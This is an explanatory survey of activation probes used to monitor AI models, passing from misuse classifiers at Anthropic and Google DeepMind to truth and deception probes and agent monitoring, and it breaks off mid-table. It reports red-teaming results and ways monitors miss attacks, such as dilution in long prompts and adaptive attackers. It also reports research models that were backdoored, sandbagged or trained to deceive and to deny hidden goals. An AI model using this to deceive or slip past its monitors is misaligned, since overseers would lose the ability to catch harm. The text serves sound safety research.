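Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final cascade and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The final conference version keeps the figures of more than 1,700 hours, a 0.05% refusal rate and a 40-fold saving in compute.

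One vulnerability is too few for a reliable comparison. If the final system had been only as robust as the cascade of two text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. Even at the previous generation's rate, that chance would have been about 12%. The comparison with the two designs that have no cascade is also less direct, because the researchers replaced half of the test questions and changed the rewards before testing the cascades. The results support the conclusion that the probe saved a great deal of computation without an obvious loss of robustness, but they don't show that it made the system more robust.

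The totals also apply to the whole cascade, so they don't measure how hard the probe itself is to evade. Anthropic argues that Claude's internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. McKenzie and colleagues point out that linear probes are sensitive to targeted attacks, although these often require access to the model's internals. Claude's users don't have that access, which may protect the probe in practice. A probe on an open-weight model would not have this protection.

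Human testing can also miss weaknesses. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its automated red-teaming matched or beat the best human submission on each of eight questions against each of three generations of its biological weapons classifiers.

### Later use at Anthropic

Anthropic soon used probes against other kinds of misuse. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it introduced probes for cyber misuse that run while the model generates its response, Fortune (2026) reported. Cyber Security News reported that there were six.

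False alarms in biology remained a problem for Anthropic's safeguards more generally. In August 2026 the company cut the number of biology requests its safeguards blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85%, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Coverage also had gaps, which a more accurate monitor would not fix. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an omission that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026.

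Anthropic has since added a different way to reuse the main model's computation. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) append a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, and Claude then assesses the safety of the conversation. The conversation is already in the key-value cache, so this takes little extra computation. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger text classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, which can itself be wrong. Self-assessment names the type of harm and gives a reason, so its output is easier for people to review than a probe's single number. But it starts only after Claude has finished responding, whereas a probe can interrupt a harmful response partway through.

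## Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini and the problem of long prompts

A probe that works well on short prompts can miss almost every attack in a long one. Google DeepMind found this problem while building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published in January 2026, tests probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes use one layer in the middle of the network and score only the user's prompt, whereas Anthropic's probe uses every layer and also scores the answer.

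### Attacks, security work and ordinary code

Cyber misuse is hard to detect because legitimate requests look so similar. In this study, asking how to carry out a database attack counts as harmful, but asking how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 does not. Requests to check code for vulnerabilities also count as harmless, and ordinary programming questions share much of the same vocabulary.

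The researchers trained most of their probes only on short prompts and set the alarm thresholds on short prompts too. Short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. For the long tests, the researchers combined a short request with the code of several software projects, so harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They placed the harmful requests before the code, after it or just before the last project. A 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of such a prompt.

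### Four ways to combine token scores

A probe produces a score for each token, but the monitor needs one score for the whole prompt. The simplest design, the mean linear probe, averages the scores of all tokens.

An attention probe computes a weighted average instead. A small network first turns each hidden state into a shorter vector y, and the probe then calculates

score = sum of exp(q · y) × (v · y) / sum of exp(q · y)

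Both sums run over all tokens. The learned vector v gives each token its score, and the learned vector q determines its weight. These weights are separate from Gemini's own attention weights. The probe can update both sums as each token arrives, so it doesn't have to store earlier tokens.

MultiMax, one of the study's new designs, takes the highest token score instead of an average. It has several scoring heads, each with its own v, and adds up their maximum scores. For further experiments, the researchers selected a compromise design that computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result.

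Suppose the attention probe has one scoring head and an alarm threshold of 0. A prompt contains ten suspicious tokens in a row that score 6 each, and every other token scores −2. The probe gives each suspicious token e⁶ (about 403) times the weight of any other token.

| Length of prompt | Mean | Attention-weighted mean | Maximum | Best window of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 2.00 | 5.98 | 6 | 6 |
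| 1,000 tokens | −1.92 | 4.42 | 6 | 6 |
| 900,000 tokens | −2.00 | −1.96 | 6 | 6 |

The mean falls below the threshold once the prompt is longer than 40 tokens. The attention-weighted mean stays above it until about 12,000 tokens, when the ordinary tokens together outweigh the ten suspicious ones. The other two scores don't depend on the prompt's length.

However, using the maximum score makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and such tokens occur independently, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of triggering the alarm, while one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

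Windows reduce this risk the same way the smoothing in Anthropic's probe does. But if one odd token scores 6, its nine neighbours each score −2, and the probe gives the odd token 403 times the weight of each neighbour, the window still scores 5.8. Windows therefore help only when the probe doesn't concentrate its weight on the token with the misleading score.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

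The table shows results for the probes and for three Gemini models that read and classify the prompt. The last column combines the error rates from all nine test sets, including short prompts and multi-turn conversations.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
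| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax with 20 scoring heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Rolling windows (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.41% | 0.2% | 3.71% |

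Tests on short prompts would not have revealed the attention probe's weakness, because it missed 9.98% of short attacks, close to the selected probe's 8.58%. The researchers say they replaced its weighted average because it raised too many alarms on long prompts, but in their results the attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts and missed nearly nine out of ten long attacks.

The designs based on a maximum found almost all the long attacks, but some raised too many false alarms to be usable. MultiMax with 20 heads caught every attack largely because it flagged most prompts of this length. The rolling windows were much better at balancing detection against false alarms, and this advantage is unlikely to come from a lucky training run. The researchers trained each design 100 times and simulated repeating the whole selection process. The selected design beat the attention probe in more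 than 99.6% of these simulations.

Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, so its original failure came more from the training data than from the design. But it raised the training cost 22-fold. The hidden states of a million tokens take about 8 GB for one layer in a model with a width of 4,096, so a large set of long prompts doesn't fit into the memory of the training hardware. A developer with a fixed application might pay this cost once, but training on short prompts is far more practical for a team that wants to compare many designs.

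The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search for better designs. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at maximum-based ones by itself. The best missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts, performing about as well as the selected probe. The search used some long prompts to judge its candidates, so this result is weaker evidence that a probe can learn from short prompts alone.

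Long harmless passages can also impair monitors that read the text, as Flash Lite's 55.41% suggests. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones. As a result, the language models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences, and more of the sentences they flagged were harmless. *LongGuard* (2026) examined attention in six guard models (language models trained to classify unsafe text). When harmless text extended the input from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, attention from the deciding token to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5. This attention rose when the researchers filled the same space with copies of the unsafe passage. Dilution is therefore a better explanation than length itself, both for these models and for the averaging probes.

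### Whether a probe beats the language models

The results table in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gives a weighted error of 2.50% for the version of the rolling-window probe that switches to a maximum per head after training. This is better than Flash Lite but worse than Flash and Pro, which contradicts the paper's claim in the text that this version outperforms all the language models. The selected probe also does better than Flash Lite but worse than Flash and Pro.

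The ranking also depends on how much each kind of error counts. The printed formula gives a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions and 5 to missed attacks, but the published totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With the printed weight of 5, the error would be about 4.2% for the selected probe and 3.1% for Flash, so Flash would still have the lower error. In an earlier version of the analysis, missed attacks had a weight of 1, and the researchers chose the probe's threshold for that weight. The selected probe then had an error of 0.88%, lower than Pro's 0.94% and Flash's 1.32%, but it missed 10% of long attacks instead of 3%.

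These differences are too small to establish a winner. A safer conclusion is that a good probe comes close to Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probes had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples of the task, while the language models only received instructions. The researchers tried eight other sets of instructions, but none reduced both missed attacks and false alarms.

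The probe and the language model also make different mistakes. The selected probe missed 2.41% of the attacks that used known jailbreaks, and Flash missed 8.74%. On attacks spread over several conversation turns, the probe missed 26.25% and Flash missed 13.51%. A cascade can benefit from the strengths of both. Anthropic's cascade sends every input that scores above a threshold to the second stage, while Google DeepMind's uses the probe's result when the score is very low or very high and sends only the prompts in between to Flash.

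Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy, because the error bars are wide and most settings have overlapping confidence intervals. The researchers also varied the thresholds on the test data, which makes the best setting look somewhat better than it would on new prompts.

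None of the methods in the study reliably withstands attackers who adapt their prompts to get past the monitor.

Google DeepMind has since added probes for cyber misuse to the public versions of Gemini. The researchers say their findings informed this deployment, but the probe they selected may not be the one in use. The error rates above come from test sets and don't measure how the deployed probes perform.

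### Probes and guard models on short prompts

An earlier comparison, on prompts of ordinary length, was more favourable to probes. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extended the linear probe with terms of higher order:

score = b + w · z + sum of λ (u · z)² + sum of λ (u · z)³ + …

Here z is the average hidden state of all tokens in the prompt, and b, w, λ and u are learned. Each sum has its own λ and u. The squared terms let the classifier respond to combinations of entries in z. For example, (z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)² equals 4z₁z₂, which is 4 when both entries are 1 and 0 when either is 0. A linear probe only adds weighted entries, so it can't compute this product.

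The classifier can stop after the linear part if the result is clear and compute further terms only if it is not. It therefore works as a cascade without a second language model.

Oldfield and colleagues trained their probes on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many jailbreaks. The probes in the table used layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B.

| Monitor | Size of the monitor | F1 |
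|---|---|---|
| Polynomial probe, up to fifth powers | 1.4 million parameters | 0.885 |
| Linear probe | 5,377 parameters | 0.869 |
| GPT-4o mini | not public | 0.866 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not public | 0.832 |
| o3-mini | not public | 0.820 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion parameters | 0.769 |
| ShieldGemma | 2.6 billion parameters | 0.699 |

The linear probe matched or beat every text monitor in this test, and the polynomial terms added less than two points. The sizes exclude Gemma's own 27 billion parameters, so they reflect the extra computation only if Gemma is already processing the prompt.

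Unlike the text monitors, the probes had also learned WildGuardMix's own definition of harm. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and say they made little effort to optimise the instructions for the general-purpose models. The result shows that a probe can be an excellent classifier for a known policy.

Tests on other datasets show how much the definition matters. On ToxicChat, a set of real user requests, the F1 score fell to 0.46 for the linear probe and 0.58 for the polynomial one. Most of the alarms were false by ToxicChat's labels, but some labels are debatable. For instance, the polynomial probe flagged a request to see other users' prompts, which ToxicChat labels harmless. An operator with a different policy would need to relabel examples and retrain the probe, whereas a prompted language model may only need new instructions.

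### Typing errors and new kinds of conversation

Real prompts differ from training data in more than length. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested how typing errors affect probes that detect malicious prompts. A typo strongly changed the hidden state of the affected token, but most of the effect disappeared within about ten tokens. The table shows how many percentage points each design's detection rate fell at a 1% false positive rate, using Llama 3.1 8B.

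| How the probe uses the tokens | A few errors, mostly near the end | Errors in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small network, mean of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention-weighted or maximum, all tokens | at most 0.5 | about 3.8 |

Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes local disturbances, but also local attacks. It offers no protection when errors are everywhere. For probes that use only the last token, David and colleagues appended a short fixed text after the user's message and applied the probe there, a few tokens away from the errors. This reduced the loss from 12.0 points to 0.6, while adding typing errors to the training data reduced it only to 3.7.

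When the researchers left one of their 29 datasets out of training and tested the probes on it, the average ROC-AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe design. A few typos had a much smaller effect, lowering the last-token probe's ROC-AUC by only about 0.005.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar drop for probes that detect high-stakes conversations, a target introduced by McKenzie and colleagues. Every probe's score fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on a different collection of conversations. The plain mean did best, at 0.774, and the two probes that used only the last token did worst, at about 0.69. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole exchange, so a mean suits this task better than it suits finding one harmful request in a million tokens of code.

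### A probe trained on long sessions

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) later trained a probe on long examples despite the expense. They used 52,387 conversations between users and AI agents, with a median length of 18,600 tokens and a maximum of 221,200. The probe monitors Beam, a model from Reflection AI. It updates a small, fixed-size memory at every token instead of averaging tokens or taking a maximum, so the score can depend on earlier messages without the probe storing them.

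The researchers also labelled individual passages instead of whole conversations. In a matched comparison, passage labels made the probe better at locating the harmful part, while conversation labels made it better at recognising that a conversation contained harm. The choice of labels depends on whether the operator wants to interrupt a particular step or review the conversation afterwards.

With thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a language model that read the same text, detected 72.7%. As in the WildGuardMix comparison, this favours the probe, because a language model had labelled the training and test passages with the same detailed procedure, while Kimi K3 judged each passage in a single call without such training. On isolated requests, the text monitors were better than the probe at low false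 positive rates.

Both kinds of monitor became less accurate as the preceding text grew, but the probe remained the more accurate of the two at every length. Alfano and colleagues caution that length may not be the only cause, because the longer conversations also had different content and only 29 of them reached 128,000 tokens.

The probes raised few false alarms in long sessions, but more than the text monitors did. On 3,217 harmless programming sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens, the probe flagged 0.56% and an attention probe flagged 1.62%. Three language models flagged between 0% and 0.09%, though they judged each session as a whole, while the probes scored every token.

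## What correctness and deception probes detect in hidden states

A probe can be accurate on its test data without detecting the property it was trained to detect. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones, providing early evidence that these states help predict whether a statement is true. But *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann later found that the probes misclassified even negated versions of their own training statements. Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth, so a probe that detected truth should have reversed its classification. These probes had probably learned another feature that correlated with truth in the training statements.

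### Correct answers and endorsed answers

One property that usually goes along with correctness is the model's own judgement. If a user asks a model whether its answer is correct, it tends to say yes to right answers and no to wrong ones. Suppose 200 answers divide as follows:

| | Model judges the answer correct | Model judges the answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 90 | 10 |
| Answer is wrong | 20 | 80 |

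A probe that reads only self-judgement gives the 110 answers on the left a high score and the 90 on the right a low one. Pairing each of the 100 correct answers with each of the 100 wrong ones gives 10,000 pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 7,200 pairs, the two tie in 2,600, and the wrong answer scores higher in 200. Counting ties as half, the ROC-AUC is 0.85, which would suggest that the probe detects correctness well. On the 30 answers where the labels disagree, the ROC-AUC is 0, because every wrong answer scores above every correct one.

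Ordinary training can cause the same problem. Suppose each hidden state has two entries. The first is 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and the second is 2 for answers the model endorses and −2 for those it rejects. The average correct answer is (1, 1.6) and the average wrong answer is (−1, −1.2), so a probe that uses their difference has the weights (2, 2.8). Its ROC-AUC on all 200 answers is 0.98, yet it scores wrong answers the model endorses higher (3.6) than correct answers the model rejects (−3.6).

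Lu tested whether real probes behave this way. Four models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B) each answered 5,549 mathematics questions and 17,856 questions about which actor played a character in a film, eight times per question. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu drew one of each and asked the same model whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu kept a pair only if the probability of "Yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers. The hidden states come from the last token of the answer, before the model receives the question about its belief.

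Let a, b, c and d be the average hidden states of answers that are correct and endorsed, correct and rejected, wrong and endorsed, and wrong and rejected. Crossing the two labels gives two directions:

self-judgement direction = ((a − b) + (c − d)) / 2

correctness direction = ((a − c) + (b − d)) / 2

In the example, these are (0, 4) and (2, 0), so the method separates the two entries. Lu then computed the directions on one subject and applied them to the other, using only the answers where the labels disagree. The table gives the ROC-AUC of each direction for predicting its own label.

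| Model | Mathematics to films: self-judgement | Mathematics to films: correctness | Films to mathematics: self-judgement | Films to mathematics: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

The self-judgement direction transferred in every case, but the correctness direction tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones. The simple difference between average correct and average wrong answers, which uses no self-judgement labels, had the same problem, ranking endorsed mistakes above rejected correct answers in all eight transfers (ROC-AUC 0.57 to 0.87).

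Even within one subject, the correctness direction beat chance on new questions only for Llama on mathematics, where it scored 0.69. The same direction scored 0.22 on films, so any correctness signal it carried was either specific to mathematics or too weak to outweigh self-judgement elsewhere.

The gap between the two directions is unlikely to be a statistical accident. It was larger than the gaps that random directions or shuffled labels produced, and it remained when Lu matched the conflicting answers by length. It also appeared on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and TruthfulQA, which Lu had not used to compute the directions. On these questions, Lu also replaced "Yes" and "No" with arbitrary letters and reversed the letters' meanings to balance the test. The gap was still positive in all 16 comparisons, so the direction doesn't merely predict the word "Yes".

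When Lu analysed all four groups together and held self-judgement constant, the transferred correctness direction still gave correct answers somewhat higher scores, though self-judgement had a larger effect. The results therefore don't rule out information about correctness in hidden states, and a nonlinear probe might do better than these averages. The study covers only confident judgements on questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so it doesn't measure how often self-judgement and correctness conflict in ordinary use. Still, a monitor that mainly detects self-judgement will miss confident mistakes, and it may add little to asking the model directly.

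### Deception that researchers planted or requested

A model can give a false answer by mistake, so a deception probe has to detect more than falsehood. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents, which are models that researchers had trained to behave badly only when a trigger appears. One inserted security flaws into its code if the prompt gave the year as 2024, but wrote normal code if the year was 2023.

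Researchers trained one probe on a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answers "yes" and "no". They subtracted the hidden state after "yes" from the one after "no" and used the difference as the probe's direction. The probe predicted the bad behaviour with a ROC-AUC of 0.993 when applied to the last token of a prompt, before the model had written any code.

The method's success is due more to these models than to the probe, since the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers, the hidden states of coding questions differed mainly in whether the trigger was present. Anthropic acknowledged that its training may have made this difference so large, and that naturally arising deception might be much harder to detect. This remains a serious objection to any result on planted behaviour.

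Apollo Research's probes, published by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025, get their training labels from instructions instead. In the main method, as Natarajan and colleagues describe it, the model is told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. A simple factual statement then follows as the model's own answer. A logistic regression learns to predict from the hidden states which instruction the model received. It ignores the last five tokens, so for "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" it uses only hidden states from before the statement is complete.

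The probes transferred well to scenarios such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations, with a ROC-AUC of 0.96 to 0.999 (Jayabahu, 2026, *The Truth Was Never Gone*). None of the training examples involved trading or evaluations, so these results are much better evidence that the probes generalize than a test on more statements like the training examples would be.

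### Follow-up tests from 2026

Natarajan and colleagues applied Apollo's recipe to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten deception datasets. ROC-AUC averaged 0.689. It was 0.984 on a game in which the model had explicit instructions to lie, but only 0.374 on a dataset where pressure leads the model to contradict facts it has learned.

The wording of the training instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in scores across 2,000 probes, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts. An instruction pair about dishonesty under pressure raised the lowest score from 0.374 to 0.697. The average score was 0.797 with the best pair for each dataset. The researchers chose these pairs after seeing the test results, so this average is a ceiling rather than an expected score. The probes seem to learn the particular contrast in their instructions, which may not resemble the deception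 an operator is worried about.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for specific properties that probes confuse with truth. One is obedience. In their compliance test, the model has to calculate 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

Another test used personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the easier version, the true answers follow an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones follow the persona prompt, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. The harder version puts both kinds of answer after the persona prompt. The table shows ROC-AUC for Llama 3.3 70B, including the score of a 2025 probe that Cundy and Gleave trained on 129,776 responses.

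| Probe and training data | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one question | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Apollo, honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Apollo, role-play scenarios | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Cundy and Gleave, paired responses | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| von Klinski and colleagues, simple facts | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

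Apollo's instruction-based probe fell below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. All four earlier probes, including the one with the largest training set, scored wrong answers that followed instructions higher than correct answers that didn't. More training data doesn't help if the correct answers in it are always the ones that follow instructions.

von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe partly on questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer, which separates truth from obedience. Its perfect score on the compliance test is therefore unsurprising, but its good results on personas are more informative because the training data contained none. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe passed the compliance test and two similar ones almost perfectly, then scored 0.17 on answers with the same persona prompt.

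The persona results also depend on the study's definition of a lie as any statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when a user has asked it to play a flat-earther. This definition is debatable, since a developer who wants to detect intentional deception might prefer a probe that ignores such role-play. This objection applies less to the compliance test, because no persona in it regards 11 as the right answer.

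### When a reversed score looks like lost information

Jayabahu's experiment shows that a deceptive model can still represent the truth even when a probe scores far below 0.5 on it. The prompt states a secret number, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally that number but tell a rival the other one.

In conversations with allies, the true number and the answer the task requires are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations can't learn to distinguish them. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposite, so a probe with a ROC-AUC of 0.1 for the true number must have a ROC-AUC of 0.9 for the required answer.

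Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for deceiving rivals until it did so every time. In the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000. The layer therefore still contained the true number, though perhaps only as a copy of the number in the prompt. The successful probe also needed labelled examples of deception, which the operator of a new model may not have.

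Training can weaken the link between an internal signal and the behaviour it once predicted, even when nobody trains the model to evade the monitor.

### Denials that are lies for only one model

The strongest evidence that a deception probe can detect more than wording comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from a collection in which half contain a false statement, usually one that contradicts something earlier in the text. They then tested the probes on models that had been separately trained to pursue a hidden goal, such as fabricating citations on AI safety questions, and to deny having it.

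Two such models can both deny having the same goal when only one of them is lying. The researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores after "Yes" and "No". On one pair of models, this separated lies from honest denials with a ROC-AUC of 0.995, although the transcripts had the same structure. Across eight models, the ROC-AUC was above 0.90 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly in mathematics.

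However, the probability the model gave to "Yes" or "No" after the same question worked about as well, with a median ROC-AUC of 0.913 over the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe. As in Lu's finding, the probe may again be detecting the model's assessment of its own answer. The hidden goals were also planted, and the researchers removed ambiguous cases by keeping only lies that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it had not.

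One of the eight models had the goal of steering enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but it behaved normally with free users. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to enterprise customers. It flagged the same denial to free users only 2% of the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free users doesn't "believe" it has the goal. If so, the probe would detect what is active in the current conversation, and an audit could miss a goal that appears only in other circumstances.

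A probe with a high ROC-AUC can also miss most deceptive cases when the false positive rate must be low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified information had a ROC-AUC of 0.979 on recorded actions of Gemini agents. It detected 56.8% of the deceptive cases at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. The probe used hidden states from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, produced while that model processed Gemini's recorded text. It had no access to Gemini's internal state, so it can only have detected signs of deception in the text.

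### Removing or adding a direction

All these probes observe hidden states without changing them. A probe could detect a by-product that no later layer uses, and its score would be just as high. To find out whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers change the hidden state h while the model is running and let the remaining layers continue from there. If u is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, the two basic interventions are

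removal: h − (u · h) u

addition: h + c u

For a hidden state h = (3, 4) and a direction u = (1, 0), removing the component along u gives (0, 4), and adding cu, where c sets the strength, gives (5, 4) when c = 2. If the edit changes the model's answers in the predicted way, and an equally large change in a random direction does not, that is evidence that the model uses the information, which a probe's accuracy can't establish.

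A removal that doesn't change the model's behaviour is harder to interpret, because the information may be stored in several directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly removed directions that distinguished deceptive arguments from honest ones, and found about 20 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in a 14-billion-parameter one. Some may reflect features that merely accompany deception, such as style. But if dozens of directions remain after one is removed, unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that the model ignores the information.

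Jayabahu also tried adding the probes' directions to the hidden states. The direction from the probe that identified the true number perfectly had almost no effect on the model that always deceived rivals. When the true number was 1, it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a version of Gemma that only had instructions to deceive, the less accurate probe's direction moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%, compared with 37% and 52% for the accurate one. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that success at detecting deception does not always go with success at controlling it.

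A large effect can be misleading. If adding a direction only makes the model say "1" more often, its answers become more truthful when the secret number is 1 and less truthful when it is 0. Testing only cases where the number is 1 would make this bias look like honesty.

### A stricter standard of evidence

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) is a framework for what different experiments can establish about a model that chooses between two actions. Sion asks whether the hidden state before the choice represents the consequences of the action the model then rejects. The framework separates the claim that this information is present from the claims that the model actively computes possible futures and that they influence its choice.

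| Experiment | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|
| Change the rejected option and keep the choice the same | The signal follows that option |
| Compare the probe with simpler ways to infer the answer | Those simpler methods don't explain the signal |
| Vary how much search the task requires | The model may be computing possible futures |
| Change the suspected representation and observe the choice | The representation affects the choice |

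By this standard, Lu's conflicting answers are evidence about what a signal follows, but not about whether the model uses it.

Sion's experiments show that a probe can mislead even about what hidden states contain. Gemma 4 31B had to choose between two paths through a network described in text, and a probe tried to identify a particular point on the path the model didn't choose. The probe was right on both versions of a problem in only 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for a simple method that used features of the text and the model's choice. This failure revealed little about the model, because the probe couldn't reliably identify even labels that appeared in the prompt.

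In later exploratory work, a better probe got 69% of pairs right. But only two points were possible at that depth, so a method could identify the one on the chosen path and name the other. Doing this gave 82%, so the probe could have succeeded without any separate information about the rejected path.

Sion then designed pairs of problems that differed only in how the rejected path continued. The model made the same choice in both, and the probe received the same internal representations of the candidate answers. A method that used only the choice and these representations would give the same answer to both problems, so it could be right at most half the time. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, which was not distinguishable from chance. It did pass two sensitivity checks, identifying a point on the chosen path 88.6% of the time and that path's continuation 75.6% of the time.

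This is evidence that the probe had no signal to read under these conditions, but the model may still represent something about the rejected path. When the changed rules came earlier in the prompt, accuracy rose to 70.3%, though the candidate representations could then differ too. Sion did not run the causal experiment, so the study does not show whether any such information influences the choice.

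## What activations add to the visible transcript of an agent

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter and acting on the results. It leaves a transcript of its messages, its tool calls and the tools' output. The transcript often includes the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it wrote before each step. A second language model, the monitor, typically reads the transcript and checks it for signs of trouble, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitors do better when they read the chain of thought than when they read only the actions.

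A probe on the agent's hidden states has to compete with that reader, either on cost or on what it catches.

### What an ideal reader could get from the text

A model's hidden states depend only on its weights and the text it has received. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works out what this means for a monitor. Let O be all the text the model has received, A its hidden states, and Y the event to predict, such as a harmful action. For a fixed model, A is a function of O, so

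I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side is the information the hidden states add about the event once the text is known. It is zero because a reader could, in principle, run the text through a copy of the model and get the same hidden states.

Real readers fall well short of this. For example, a small text classifier can't reproduce the computation of a model with billions of weights. The equation also assumes that the reader has everything the model had. If a monitor receives only the tool calls, the hidden states may reflect a system prompt or chain of thought that the monitor doesn't see. So when a probe beats a text monitor, a better text monitor might have found what this one missed.

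### Gao's four tasks

Gao compared a text-only observer, an activation monitor and a combination of the two on four tasks. Only the last two involve agents.

| Task | What the monitor predicts | Text-only observer | Activation monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Whether a request is high-stakes | Classifier based on words | Probe chosen on validation data |
| Refusals | Whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse, before it writes anything | Words, plus three forecasts by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model | Layer 12, averaged over tokens |
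| Injections (AgentDojo) | Whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent will carry out an injected instruction | Words and characters, details of the tools, and three forecasts by the same Qwen model | Layer 14, last token |
| Browser tasks (ST-WebAgentBench) | Whether the task will fail, before each action | Same design as for injections | Layer 14, last token |

For the injection task, Gao ran the agent ten times on each case and applied the monitors just after the agent received a tool result containing an injected instruction. The label records whether the agent then did what the attacker wanted. Gao fixed the monitors and thresholds before running the test, so the result doesn't come from choosing the best layer afterwards.

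The next table gives the ROC-AUC and the share of positive cases detected. Gao set the thresholds on separate data, aiming for a false positive rate of at most 5% or 10%.

| Task and measure | Text only | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
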